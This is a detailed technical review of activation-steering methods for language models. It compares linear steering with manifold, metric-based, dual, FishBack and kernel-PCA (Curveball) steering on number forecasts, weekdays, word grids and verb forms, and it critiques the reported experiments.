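Sarfati and colleagues attribute the widening to the curvature of the manifold. But for exact normal distributions, a straight path at the last layer would cause almost no widening. Only a rescaling step and a matrix multiplication remain between this layer and the token scores. Ignoring the rescaling, an activation halfway between two others gives every token the average of its two scores. The score of a number x under a normal distribution is, up to a constant,

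−(x − μ)²/2σ² = μx/σ² − x²/2σ² − μ²/2σ²

The last term is the same for every x, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. With σ fixed, raising μ adds a multiple of x to the scores, which moves them in a straight line. Averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 gives the scores for a mean of 500, with a standard deviation of exactly 100. Goodfire accepts that linear steering works when a concept lies on a straight line, and exact normal distributions with the same standard deviation would lie on one in the output scores.

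The model's forecasts are only approximately normal, and a small departure from normal could explain the widening. If each forecast spreads 1% of its probability evenly over all 1,000 numbers, the standard deviation of the forecasts at either end rises only from 100 to about 105. But averaging their scores then gives a halfway forecast with a standard deviation of about 195.

The difference comes from numbers that the model almost never predicts. A normal distribution centred on 700 makes 300 about 3,000 times less likely than 700, and this low score keeps 300 unlikely in the average. With the extra 1%, 300 is only about 350 times less likely, so it remains fairly plausible in the halfway forecast. The rescaling would probably have the opposite effect, because an average of two activations is usually shorter than either, and stretching it back to full length makes the forecast narrower.

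This calculation is only an illustration, but it is compatible with the curvature explanation, because probability in the tails of the forecasts would itself make the scores follow a curve as the mean changes. The calculation also suggests that a forecast can look almost perfectly normal at both ends of a straight path and still be badly wrong in the middle.

### What keeps the spread at 100

The spline had an advantage over the straight path because it passes through the centroid for a mean of 500. As with the weekdays, someone who has that centroid could also steer straight to it with an ordinary vector. The experiment therefore shows only that the activations for 300 and 700 are not enough to locate the activation for 500.

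The spline also holds the spread constant because Sarfati and colleagues fitted it to centroids that all came from prompts with a standard deviation of 100. If the standard deviation had instead risen from 60 at a mean of 300 to 140 at a mean of 700, the spline would have widened the forecast as it raised the mean, while still following natural activations. A path along a manifold changes any property that varied with the target in the examples used to fit it, and preserves those that stayed constant.

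### The route the model takes without steering

Changing the numbers in the prompt can also move the model's forecast from 300 to 700, without any steering. Sarfati and colleagues gave the model 1,000 numbers from the distribution with mean 300, then switched to the one with mean 700. The forecast's mean moved quickly to 700, but the standard deviation rose sharply at first and took about 300 tokens to return to 100.

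This was faster than an observer would adjust if they assumed that all the numbers came from one fixed normal distribution. Even after 300 of the new numbers, that observer would estimate a mean of 392 and a standard deviation of 196. When the team switched back and forth several times in one prompt, the model's later transitions were quicker and its activations took a more direct route.

When the model changes its own forecast, it leaves the curve of constant spread and becomes temporarily less certain, which makes sense when the evidence has just changed. Wide forecasts with intermediate means therefore occur naturally, so the widening under linear steering doesn't by itself show that the steered activations are unnatural. The widening is still a side effect, because the task was to keep the spread fixed. Comparing the activations recorded after a switch with those on the straight path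 could show whether linear steering reproduces this natural uncertainty.

### One probe for each value

The team also tried steering with linear probes. They trained a classifier at each layer to tell the nine means from 300 to 700 apart, using 80% of the activations for training and the rest for testing. The classifier learns one direction Ψ(μ) for each mean, and gives an activation h the score

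f(h, μ) = h · Ψ(μ)

It then picks the mean with the highest score. Accuracy rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last, compared with 0.11 for random guessing. Yocum and colleagues introduced the term "linear field probe" for a set of probes whose directions change smoothly with the mean, μ. There is no reason to expect the directions of separate classifiers for cats, horses and raccoons to change smoothly, because these categories don't lie on a scale.

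Sarfati and colleagues found that directions for nearby means were similar, and that they could approximate the probe for 350 by blending the probes for 300 and 400. But the probes worked only locally. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 did progressively worse on more distant pairs.

A straight line could also produce this local transfer, which the team interprets as a sign of curvature. A threshold between 300 and 350 puts 400 and 450 on the same side, so the probe can't separate them unless someone resets the threshold. The probes' directions are better evidence of curvature, because on a straight line all nine probes could differ along a single direction, but the fitted probes needed several.

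The team first pushed the activations along a single direction, the probe direction for 700 minus the one for 300. This widened the forecast, as steering along the difference of centroids did. They then fitted a spline through the nine probes, using only the main directions along which the probes vary, and used it to change the direction of the push as the mean rose. This kept the standard deviation near 100 only while the mean moved from about 300 to 500.

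A good probe can make a poor steering vector because it is trained to separate activations, and the direction it learns need not lead to the activations for the next value. Similarly, height separates adults from toddlers, but a toddler stretched to adult height wouldn't look like an adult. Probes also provide no natural step size, because their directions don't indicate how far apart the activations are.

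The reproduction in *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* suggests a further reason for the limited range. The original paper doesn't make clear exactly how the team combined the probes, so the reproduction uses its own version, which sets the size of the push separately from its direction. In this version, the curved and straight routes end at the same activation, because the blended probe at the end is the probe for 700. The curved route can therefore delay the straight route's side effect, but the side effect is just as large by the end.

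Some claims about the probes are also less certain. In the reproduction, blended probes resembled the trained ones much less closely than the paper reports, even with the team's own code. The number of directions the probes need at the last layer depended on the training algorithm. Peronnet, who also repeats the experiment in a public notebook, *The Shape of Beliefs*, likewise notes that some of the paper's settings are unclear. These problems don't affect the comparison between the straight path and the centroid spline.

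Other ways of steering with probes may do better. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) describes a method called dual steering and proves that it changes a target concept while minimising other changes.

### The two properties interact

The experiments so far move the mean at one fixed spread. To control both properties, one would like to learn the effect of each separately and add the two effects together:

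c(μ, σ) ≈ c(500, 100) + (effect of changing μ) + (effect of changing σ)

Here c(μ, σ) is the centroid for a given mean and standard deviation. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one spline to the means and another to the standard deviations, then used this sum to predict the centroids for other combinations. The predictions did not match the real centroids. In the reproduction, they were accurate near the starting point and worst when the mean and standard deviation were both far from it.

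The formula for the scores explains why at least part of this failure is unavoidable. The mean μ appears in it as μx/σ², where σ is the standard deviation, so the effect of a given push on the mean depends on the spread. A push that raises μ from 500 to 600 when σ is 100 would raise it only to 525 when σ is 50, but to 900 when σ is 200. A steering vector tuned on one kind of prompt could therefore be too weak on a second kind and far too strong on a third, even if every forecast were exactly normal.

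Interactions like this also mean that fitting a manifold takes more data. With two properties and nine values of each, 17 centroids would be enough if the effects added up. If they don't, fitting the whole surface may require all 81 combinations. With five properties, the totals would be 41 and 59,049. A smooth surface could need fewer, but fitting it would still require examples in which the properties vary together.

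### Words on a grid

Wurgaft and colleagues tested two coordinates on a structure that the model learns entirely from its prompt. They used a design by Core Francisco Park and colleagues that randomly assigns ordinary nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a grid. The prompt is a 2,048-word walk across this grid. Each step moves to a neighbouring square, never straight back to the previous one, and adds that square's word. To predict the next word, the model must infer which words are neighbours.

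The team gave Llama 3.1 8B a 5×5 grid of words and a 9×9 cylinder, which is a grid that wraps around in one direction. On the cylinder, the model placed more than 80% of its probability on neighbouring words. Because the layout is random, the model could not have learned it from how often the words appear together in ordinary text, which is probably how it learned the weekday circle.

The team fitted a surface to the centroids with a thin-plate spline, the two-dimensional counterpart of the cubic spline. It passes through every centroid with as little total bending as possible. They used each word's true position on the grid as its coordinates. The surface for the 5×5 grid is dome-shaped, which the team attributes to the walk visiting inner squares more often than outer ones.

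As in the weekday experiments, the researchers checked whether distances between activations matched distances between outputs. Measuring activation distances along the fitted surface gave a correlation of 0.99 for both layouts, while measuring them in a straight line gave 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder. Supplying the true positions helps raise the 0.99 correlation, just as supplying the order helped with letters and ages. It affects the straight-line correlations less, because they use a surface fitted with those positions only for the output distances. The straight-line correlations are therefore only somewhat better evidence that the model has arranged the words according to the layout.

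### Movement along one axis

Wurgaft and colleagues then steered between pairs of squares, averaging the outputs over five prompts. When they moved along a row of the fitted surface, probability passed through the squares in order and stayed near the same row. Moving along a column worked the same way. They call this "factored control". On the straight path, probability jumped between the squares at either end.

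The evidence for factored control is a set of plots of example paths. The team does not report how far the outputs drift along the other axis, or the output energy for the grid or the cylinder. A simple measure of drift would be the average row of the words the model predicts. A square in the middle row, row 3, has two neighbours in its own row, one in the row above and one in the row below, so the average is 3. If the average changes during steering along row 3, the outputs have drifted. Rows at the edge need a different baseline, because a square in row 1 has no neighbour above it and its average without drift is about 1.3.

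Without such a measurement, it is hard to say how much better manifold steering is at keeping the other coordinate unchanged. The reported failure of linear steering is a jump between the two ends of the path, which affects the coordinate that was supposed to change. On a perfect cylinder, a straight path between two points at the same height stays at that height, but for words four steps apart on a ring of nine, its midpoint is only 17% of the way from the axis to the surface. Linear steering might therefore disrupt the model's representation of position around the ring without changing the height.

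Llama 3.1 70B forms separate weekday circles for easier and harder sums, which gives another pair of coordinates, the day and the model's uncertainty about it. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that this geometry could be used to adjust a model's confidence. That would require moving from one circle to another without changing the day, but they steered only around each circle.

### Coordinates for ordinary language

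In both experiments, the researchers generated the prompts from known coordinates, so they could vary one coordinate while holding the other fixed. They could also read both from the model's next-token probabilities. Few concepts in ordinary language allow this, but colour may be one. According to Goodfire's *Neural Geometry* (2026), models arrange colours by hue, saturation and lightness, so one could try to steer a description towards a lighter colour and measure any change in hue.

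Another option is to ask the model for coordinates. Goodfire's *Stories in Space* tracks the emotions in a story by asking the model about them after each sentence, and reports that probes can also read the emotions from its activations. Ratings like these could be used to fit a curve and to measure side effects. But they would cover only the emotions the model was asked about, and an error in the ratings would affect both the curve and the test of it.

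Sarfati and colleagues acknowledge that their results are limited to numbers and that continuous scales are harder to identify in language. Even with a good scale for the target property, it would be hard to hold other properties constant. For example, if someone fits a curve to replies ranging from blunt to polite, and the polite replies are also longer and more agreeable, steering toward politeness along the curve will also make the model more long-winded and agreeable. A steering vector made from the same replies would have the same problem.

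To avoid this side effect, the collection would need blunt and polite replies that agree with the user equally often, just as every prompt used to build the number spline had the same standard deviation. Whoever builds the collection has to know in advance which side effects to prevent.

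## Choosing the path by its effect on the model's output

One can measure the distance between two activations by how much the model's output changes between them, and then look for the shortest path, instead of fitting a curve through activations. In principle, this removes the need to know in advance which side effects to prevent, because any change in the output makes a path longer.

### Path length under a metric

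Wurgaft and colleagues describe this approach, their own spline and ordinary linear steering in one framework. Cut a path into many small steps and write each step as Δ, a list of 4,096 changes to the activation. A metric G assigns a square matrix G(h) to each activation h, and the matrix sets the length of a step taken there:

length of a step = √(Δᵀ G(h) Δ)

The length of the path is the sum over its steps, and a geodesic minimises that sum. The framework has three metrics:

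- flat: G_I = I
- density: G_E(h) = I / (α·e^(−E(h)) + β)
- pullback: G_F(h) = J(h)ᵀ g J(h) + εI

I is the identity matrix, so the flat metric gives ordinary length and its geodesics are straight lines.

In the density metric, e^(−E(h)) is large where the model's natural activations are crowded and close to zero where there are none. The positive constants α and β set how strongly this affects length. Steps through crowded regions count as short, so a geodesic detours to stay in them. In the idealised week, the arc from Monday to Thursday is 1.38 times as long as the chord. It becomes the shorter route once a step along the circle counts as less than about 72% of the length of the same step across the empty middle.

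Wurgaft and colleagues treat their spline as a geodesic of the density metric, although they fitted it without estimating a density. If the days form seven separate clusters, as Gupta and colleagues concluded, most of the spline also passes through empty space, so a metric based on an estimated density would favour it less.

In the pullback metric, J(h) is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output number changes per unit change in each activation number. For a small step Δ, JΔ approximates the change in output, and g measures the size of that change. If the outputs are square roots of probabilities, g can be the identity matrix, and the size is then the Hellinger distance up to a constant.

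The small term εI gives some length to steps that don't affect the output, as most steps don't. To a first approximation, at most seven independent directions out of 4,096 can change a weekday output at any point, because the output's eight numbers must stay on the sphere.

The pullback metric penalises changes in the model's output, whereas the density metric penalises activations that the model doesn't normally produce, regardless of their effect on the output. A path that is short under the pullback metric can therefore pass far from natural activations. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers have also used pullback metrics to construct adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that make a classifier give the wrong answer.

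### Working backwards from natural outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the density and pullback metrics nevertheless lead to almost the same paths. To test this, they ran their experiment in reverse, choosing a path along the behaviour manifold and searching for activations that would produce it.

For each pair of answers, the targets were 20 evenly spaced outputs along the behaviour manifold. A smooth activation path ran through ten movable points, which started on the straight line between the two centroids. An optimiser moved the points until the outputs matched the targets as closely as possible, averaged over 16 prompts. It could move them along only 32 of the 64 directions used for the spline.

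The team compared the result with the path along the activation manifold using

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances to the manifold path) / (sum of squared distances to the optimised path's own average)

A value of 1 means the optimised path lies exactly on the manifold path. The last column shows this score for a straight line.

| Task | Optimised path | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
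| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On all four tasks, the optimised paths resembled the activation manifold more than straight lines did (p < 0.001). The search began on the straight line, so the optimisation must have bent the path towards the manifold.

Some of the resemblance may come from a small penalty, used for months, letters and ages, that kept each activation's length close to that of the centroids. This penalty would tend to push the path outwards from the chord, towards the manifold. Weekdays had no such penalty and still scored 0.77, so it can't be the whole explanation. The score also leaves out directions in which the manifold path hardly extends, so an optimised path could deviate far from it in those directions without lowering the score.

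The targets also include the intermediate answers. A path from Monday to Thursday had to make the model say "Tuesday" and then "Wednesday" by changing activations only a few layers before the output. Activations that do this would probably look at least somewhat like the natural ones for Tuesday and Wednesday. The test is therefore better evidence that particular outputs correspond to particular activations than that the model uses the parts of the curve between those activations.

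The lower score on ages may be partly because the path has only ten movable points. There are 54 other ages between 36 and 91, and a smooth curve through ten points can't follow every turn of a spline that passes through all of those ages.

### Learning the distances without labelled prompts

The reverse test still needs labelled outputs in a known order, because its targets come from the behaviour manifold. Oozeer and colleagues tried to do without labelled outputs. They also wanted to avoid computing the exact pullback metric, which requires a new Jacobian through the rest of the model at every point on a path.

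A small network, the encoder φ, compresses each activation into a short list, from 7 numbers for weekdays to 91 for ages. Training adjusts φ so that the ordinary distance between φ(h₁) and φ(h₂) matches the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs for h₁ and h₂. The encoder's Jacobian then replaces the model's in the metric, giving J_φᵀJ_φ + εI. To find a path, an optimiser starts with a straight line divided into 50 steps and moves the points in between to reduce the total length under this metric.

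Each encoder was trained on about 1,000 prompts. For weekdays, these were 49 questions, each in 21 wordings. Training did not use answer labels or specify that the days form a loop, but it did require a list of the possible answers, such as the seven day names, to compute the outputs. The tests used labelled centroids as endpoints, so choosing a destination still required labels.

A different encoder learned its distances from the activations alone, without labels or model outputs. It used PHATE, a method that links each activation to its nearest neighbours and compares where random walks from different activations lead. This encoder arranged the days around a closed loop in every wording, but in this experiment, steering with it gave almost the same results as steering along a straight line.

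### The spline loses its advantage

Oozeer and colleagues reran the four tasks from the original study and compared their learned metric with a straight line and with the labelled spline. The table shows output energy, where lower values mean more natural output.

| Task | Straight line | Labelled spline | Learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 |
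| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 |

The learned metric won clearly on weekdays and months but lost on letters and ages. The first two columns matter more for comparing curved and straight steering. Wurgaft and colleagues found the spline more natural on all four tasks, by a factor of 2.8 on average. In the rerun, the spline and the straight line were almost equal on weekdays, and the straight line did slightly better on months and ages.

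The two paths probably tied on weekdays because the steering barely worked. At the end of either path, the model gave the target day a probability of only 4.9%, and a day was the most likely next token at no more than 5% of the points along the way. If steering rarely makes the model name a day, the shape of the path can make little difference.

Wurgaft and colleagues summed the energy over 50 points, while the rerun's values appear to be averages. If so, the rerun's 0.101 corresponds to about 5.1 on the original scale, where the straight line scored 0.93 and the spline 0.34. Both older methods would then have done far worse in the rerun than in the original study.

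The change of model may have contributed to the failure, but it can't explain it by itself. The original study used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the rerun used the Instruct version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions. An Instruct model might begin its answer with a word other than the day. But when Oozeer and colleagues replaced the whole activation in the Instruct model, as they did for the learned metric, a day was the most likely token at every point.

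The rule for inserting activations is a more likely cause. The original study applied the 64-direction rule only to the spline. This rule leaves the rest of the prompt's activation in place, which probably made little difference with 49 weekday prompts in a single wording. The rerun applied the rule to both paths and used 21 wordings of every question. If the team fitted the 64 directions to all these prompts, the directions had to cover differences in wording as well as in the answer. Much of the information about the answer could then lie outside these directions, where steering didn't change it.

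There may also be a simpler technical problem. Standard software for finding such directions subtracts the average activation before calculating coordinates, but the published insertion formula doesn't subtract it from the prompt's activation. If the team computed the path's coordinates in the standard way, every inserted activation would lack part of the average, which would affect both paths equally.

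None of this fully explains the result for ages. The target age was always the top answer at the end of the path, and the spline took the model through 95% of the ages in between. Yet the spline scored slightly worse than the straight line, probably because output energy doesn't measure progress. In Hellinger distance, the output moved 8.1 in total along the spline and only 0.54 along the straight line. So the rerun doesn't support the claim that the spline is more natural, but it is too weak a test to refute the original finding.

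### Sixty-four directions or all 4,096

The learned metric had an advantage over the other two methods because its paths replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unequal. This inequality affects the result they emphasise most, how strongly each method reaches the target. The table shows the probability of the target answer at the end of the path.

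| Task | Straight line and spline | Learned metric |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 4.9% | 20.2% |
| Months | 12.8% | 46.7% |
| Letters | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Ages | 13.8% | 78.5% |

Since every path ends at the target's centroid, a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions would end with exactly the same probabilities as the learned path. The stronger endpoint therefore comes from replacing the whole activation, not from the learned metric.

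The metric could still be the reason for the lower energy on weekdays and months. Comparing the learned path with a straight line in the full space would test this, but the team did not run this control and lists it as follow-up work. Within the 64 directions, they trained 15 encoders for weekdays and 7 for months, and all of them performed like the straight line. Seven of the weekday encoders were trained on output distances, so that kind of training was not enough to improve steering.

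It is also unclear whether the learned paths are curved. A path that followed the idealised weekday circle would bow away from the straight line between its endpoints by 11% of that line's length for neighbouring days, and by 40% for days three apart. Oozeer and colleagues don't report how far the paths bow for their main method, and their pictures of paths show the PHATE encoder instead.

Indirect evidence suggests that the paths may be nearly straight. The optimiser starts from the straight line and treats the metric as fixed when calculating which way to move each point. This removes the term that would pull a path sideways into regions where steps are shorter under the metric.

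Oozeer and colleagues also computed the exact pullback metric for weekdays, which took about three minutes of GPU time per pair, compared with 30 seconds for the learned metric. The two metrics produced paths with identical energies that differed by only 0.2% of the distance between endpoints. The encoder's distances had a good but far from perfect correlation of 0.93 with the output distances, so the metrics differ somewhat, and the simplest explanation for the close agreement is that both left the path close to where it started. The team instead takes the agreement as proof that the encoder is a good substitute.

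If the saved paths are nearly straight, then in the weekday test a nearly straight path through the full space scored twelve times better than a curved path confined to 64 directions. The result would then count against curved steering, although it seems to support it. Measuring how far the saved paths lie from a straight line would settle the question.

### The shortest route between two answers

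Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the learned metric was outperformed on letters and ages because the encoder's geometry matches the model's less closely as the number of answers grows. Even with a perfect encoder, the shortest route between two outputs would usually skip the answers in between, which is a more basic problem.

Suppose the model starts certain of Monday and ends certain of Thursday. On the sphere of square-rooted probabilities, the shortest route is a quarter of a circle, with an even split between Monday and Thursday at its midpoint. A route that passes through certainty of Tuesday and then of Wednesday is three times as long. The path that changes the output least would therefore lower the probability of Monday while raising that of Thursday.

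Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by defining distance along the behaviour manifold, so the path must pass through the intermediate days. But fitting that manifold requires the labels and the order that Oozeer and colleagues wanted to do without.

The results fit this explanation. The learned paths passed through 63% of the intermediate days, 50% of the months, 28% of the letters and 14% of the ages. On ages, the output moved a total of 1.10 in Hellinger distance, close to the 1.11 length of a quarter circle. The spline's total was 8.1, which Oozeer and colleagues interpret as overshooting because the largest possible distance between two outputs is 1. However, a path through dozens of different answers has to be long, so a total above 1 does not by itself show overshooting.

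Weekdays were easier because the outputs were already very similar. Even at the end of the learned path, the target day had only 20% of the probability, and the output moved just 0.31 over the whole path. Gradually changing one such output into another keeps the intermediate outputs close to natural ones.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* describes a related contrast at the last layer. Moving in a straight line between two activations favours outputs that are plausible at both ends, while averaging in a space based on the outputs gives a mixture of the outputs at each end. One example uses a model that matches images to captions, with "a black dog" and "a white dog" as the two ends. At the midpoint of the straight line, the model favoured a picture of a black-and-white dog, whereas at the output-based midpoint it divided its probability between pictures that fit either caption.

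The better choice depends on the task. In the number experiment, the team was trying to avoid widening the forecast's spread as a side effect. A mixture of the forecasts for 300 and 700 would widen it, whereas a straight line between exactly normal forecasts would not.

### Changing one concept and little else

Measuring distance through the output is better suited to changing one concept by a set amount, with as little effect on the rest of the output as possible, than to finding a path between two specified ends. For example, suppose a model is about to choose between "father", "uncle" and "friend". Steering towards female words should move the probability of "father" to "mother" and of "uncle" to "aunt", and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged.

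*The Information Geometry of Softmax* gives a method for this, called dual steering, and proves when it is optimal. At the last layer, the probability of a token y is proportional to exp(λ·γ_y), where λ is the activation and γ_y is a fixed vector for that token. A linear probe β reads the concept:

P(female) = σ(β·λ + b)

The function σ converts any number into a probability, and b is a constant. Ordinary steering adds β to the activation λ. Dual steering adds it to φ(λ), the average of all the token vectors weighted by their current probabilities:

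φ(λ′) = φ(λ) + tβ

According to the theorem, dual steering finds the steered activation λ′ that changes the output least while giving the probe a required reading, if such an activation exists. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of old to new probabilities, weighted by the old ones.

The gradient of the KL divergence at λ′ is φ(λ′) − φ(λ). At the minimum, this gradient must be zero along every direction that keeps the probe's output fixed, so it must be a multiple of β.

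The theorem also covers side effects, because the divergence splits into two parts:

total change = (original probability on the word pairs) × (change in the concept) + (change in everything else)

The first part is the same for every activation with the required probe reading. Minimising the total therefore minimises the change in everything else.

This second result needs two strong assumptions. The probe must give the correct probability of the concept for every activation, even activations unlike those used to build it, which the paper calls a "stringent requirement". The concept must also be separate from everything else in the output. For example, if "mother" has 30% of the probability shared by "father" and "mother", then "aunt" must have 30% of the probability shared by "uncle" and "aunt". Both assumptions will hold only approximately for real models.

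There is also a practical difficulty, because φ(λ) can't leave the region spanned by the token vectors. When the model is confident in a few tokens, a direct step along β may be impossible. The team therefore takes many small steps in λ, finding the direction v of each from

(C + αI)v = β

C is the covariance of the token vectors under the current probabilities. Like the pullback metric, it measures how much a small step changes the output. The small constant α keeps the equation solvable.

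The team tested dual steering on Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google, by changing verb forms and switching from English to French. In one example, the text began "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and steering towards third-person verbs should change the next word from "maintain" to "maintains". Ordinary steering also moved a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it directly from "maintain" to "maintains".

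Across the experiments, dual steering did better than ordinary steering on three measures of side effects: the total probability of the word pairs, the KL divergence of everything other than the concept, and changes in the ranking of the alternatives. But when β was a difference of centroids, which is the usual steering vector, ordinary steering also kept the KL divergence low for several concepts. Its main remaining side effect was reshuffling the ranking.

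The choice of prompts may have helped ordinary steering here. The team kept only prompts whose three most likely tokens belonged to the word pairs and together had at least 70% of the probability. According to the paper, ordinary steering tends to work well when nearly all the probability is already on such pairs, because little of it can move to other tokens.

### From the last layer to the middle ones

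Most steering takes place in earlier layers, which the theorem doesn't cover. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extended the idea to those layers by pulling C back through the rest of the model. If J is now the Jacobian from the steered layer to the last one, the metric is G = JᵀCJ, and the probe becomes q = Jᵀβ at the steered layer. The step that changes the concept by a fixed amount with the least change in output is then proportional to

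G⁻¹q

In practice, adding a small term makes G invertible. The method takes repeated steps of this kind and recalculates the direction as it goes, using an approximation for the larger models.

The experiments tested three changes to verbs: "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". Side effects were compared after each method had brought the new form to the same share of the probability, at levels ranging from 30% to 90%. The table shows the median ratio of the other method's off-target KL divergence to FishBack's, so values above 1 favour FishBack.

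| Model | Contrastive activation addition | FishBack's procedure with a flat metric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3 8B, early and middle layers | 2.22 | 1.79 |
| Qwen3 8B, early and middle layers | 1.77 | 2.45 |

FishBack had fewer side effects than contrastive activation addition, the averaged steering vector of Panickssery and colleagues, in 69–71% of cases.

The last column is better evidence about geometry because the two versions use the same steps and the same probe, and differ only in the metric. The version with the output-based metric does better. The rerun of the weekday task did not isolate the metric's effect in this way.

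The output-based metric's advantage over the flat metric was no longer statistically significant at layer 24 of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, or at layer 27 in Qwen3. Wurgaft et al. and Oozeer et al. both steered at layer 28 of a closely related Llama model. If the same pattern holds for weekdays and ages, an output-based metric would have little advantage over a flat one at that layer. That would also fit the suspicion that the learned paths were almost straight.

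Wang and colleagues compare two methods only on cases where both reached the target, which left 142 cases for the ordinary steering vector on Llama. They also measure side effects after rescaling the probabilities of all unrelated tokens to add up to 1, so the score would be zero if steering took probability from the verbs and spread it over the other tokens in their existing proportions. The total probability of the word pairs, which *The Information Geometry of Softmax* also reports, would show this loss.

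Dual steering and FishBack both use pairs of tokens that differ only in the target concept, and Oozeer and colleagues need a list of possible answers. Such lists are easy to write for verb endings or days of the week, but there is none for rudeness, because the same words can be rude in one reply and friendly in another.

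## Power-seeking, humour and rudeness: steering in curved coordinates

Examples of rude and friendly replies are easy to collect. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) fit curved coordinates to the activations from such examples. Like an ordinary steering vector, their method needs only two labelled groups, with no order or scale within them. They tested it on eight traits in two small models and concluded that it consistently outperforms linear steering. Their results support this for multiple-choice questions but not for open-ended writing.

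### Squares and products as extra coordinates

Kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) extends each activation with products of its own numbers, then finds the directions along which the longer lists vary most. For an activation with two numbers, the quadratic version is

(x₁, x₂) → (x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂², x₁x₂)

Some curved arrangements become linearly separable in the longer list. For example, a threshold on x₁² + x₂² separates the two nested rings that a linear probe on x₁ and x₂ cannot separate.

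An activation in Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 numbers, so its quadratic list would have about 2.1 million. The method avoids writing the list out by using a kernel, a function that gives the dot product of two long lists directly from the two short ones:

k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)^p

If x and y are single numbers, γ = 1 and p = 2, then k = 1 + 2xy + x²y². This is the dot product of (1, √2x, x²) and (1, √2y, y²). PCA uses only the dot products between training examples, so it doesn't need the lists themselves.

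Raval and colleagues used p = 2 or 3, fitted each trait's coordinates to at most 2,000 activations, and kept the 20 coordinates with the most variation. These coordinates capture whatever differs most among the examples, which could include the topic or the length of the reply, so they need not reflect the trait.

### The algorithm

Write φ(h) for the 20 coordinates of an activation h, and ψ for an approximate map from coordinates back to activations. Raval and colleagues steer as follows:

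1. Average the coordinates of the examples without the trait to get z₀, and of those with it to get z₁. Divide z₁ − z₀ by its length to get a direction ẑ.
2. At each new token, map the activation into the coordinates and back, and record what is lost: r = h − ψ(φ(h)).
3. Add αẑ to the coordinates, map the result back, and restore the lost part: h′ = ψ(φ(h) + αẑ) + r.

Substituting the second step into the third gives

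h′ = h + [ψ(φ(h) + αẑ) − ψ(φ(h))]

So Curveball still adds a vector to the activation, but the vector depends on the starting activation. At α = 0 the bracketed term is zero, so the activation is unchanged, however inaccurate the map back is.

Restoring r preserves information that 20 coordinates can't hold, but the steered activation may then not lie on the fitted surface. Suppose the surface is a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin and an activation lies outside it, at (1.1, 0). The nearest point on the circle is (1, 0), so the lost part, r, is (0.1, 0). Steering halfway around the circle moves (1, 0) to (−1, 0), and adding r back gives (−0.9, 0), which is inside the circle.

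### Getting back to an activation

Mapping coordinates back to an activation is the hardest part, because most combinations of coordinates don't correspond to any activation. *Kernel PCA and De-Noising in Feature Spaces* (Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues, 1998) described this problem and proposed approximate solutions.

If a single number x determines each activation, with coordinates (x, x²), then the points for x = −1 and x = 1 are (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and their midpoint is (0, 1). This midpoint is not on the curve, since x = 0 gives (0, 0). The nearest points on the curve are at x = −0.71 and x = 0.71, and they are equally close. A rule that always chose the nearest point would therefore jump from −0.71 to 0.71 as the target crossed the midpoint.

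The main text of *Curveball Steering* describes a kernel-weighted rule instead, which averages the training activations and gives more weight to those with coordinates near the target:

ψ(z) = Σ wᵢhᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

In the example, training points placed symmetrically around zero would give x = 0 at the midpoint, with no jump, but averaging pulls everything towards the middle. With training points at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and σ set to the median distance between their coordinates (the paper's default), the rule maps the coordinates of x = −1 back to −0.32, so the lost part is −0.68. Moving the coordinates to those of x = 1 and restoring the lost part gives −0.35, about a third of the intended movement. No steering strength would take the activation past 0.32.

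According to the paper's appendix, the team used this average for artificial data and kernel ridge regression for the language models. Ridge regression learns a function that predicts each training activation from its coordinates, with a penalty on large coefficients. The library the team used for kernel PCA, scikit-learn, includes this method. Thoughtworks' *Curveball steering*, an article presenting the same work, also describes the map back as a learned regression. However, the appendix adds that the weighted average was more stable for steering, so there is some doubt about which rule produced the main results.

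The two rules behave very differently at high strengths because the weighted average can never leave the range of the training activations, whereas a regression can. If the regression uses the same polynomial kernel, the change to the activation can grow with the square or cube of α.

In the small example, regression would recover x from the first coordinate. Moving from (−1, 1) to (1, 1) would then take x steadily from −1 to 1, as linear steering does. Steering with the full list of squares and products would also be linear, because the list contains the original numbers, and adding a fixed vector to the list and then reading off those numbers adds a fixed vector to the activation. Curveball's path bends only because the method keeps 20 coordinates and estimates everything else from them.

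A later method, described in *Beyond Linear Activation Steering* (2026), avoids the problem by learning coordinates that it can invert exactly.

### A sphere that shrinks as it curves

Raval and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where they could set the curvature. They placed two classes of points on separate patches of a sphere, embedded the sphere in 512 dimensions, and steered from one class towards the other. They varied the curvature κ from 0.1 to 20 and the strength α from 0 to 20. For each combination, they measured how far the steered points were from the target class's centroid and from the nearest training points. The second distance shows how far steering has moved the points off the manifold.

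The methods performed similarly when κ was below 2. When κ was above 10, points steered by Curveball stayed about three times closer to the training data. Curveball was at least competitive on distance to the target in 72.9% of all combinations.

The design confounds curvature with size, because the sphere's radius is 10/κ. As κ rises from 0.1 to 20, the radius shrinks by a factor of 200, while the range of steering strengths stays the same. A push that is short compared with the largest sphere can go far beyond the smallest one, and would also overshoot a flat dataset shrunk by the same factor.

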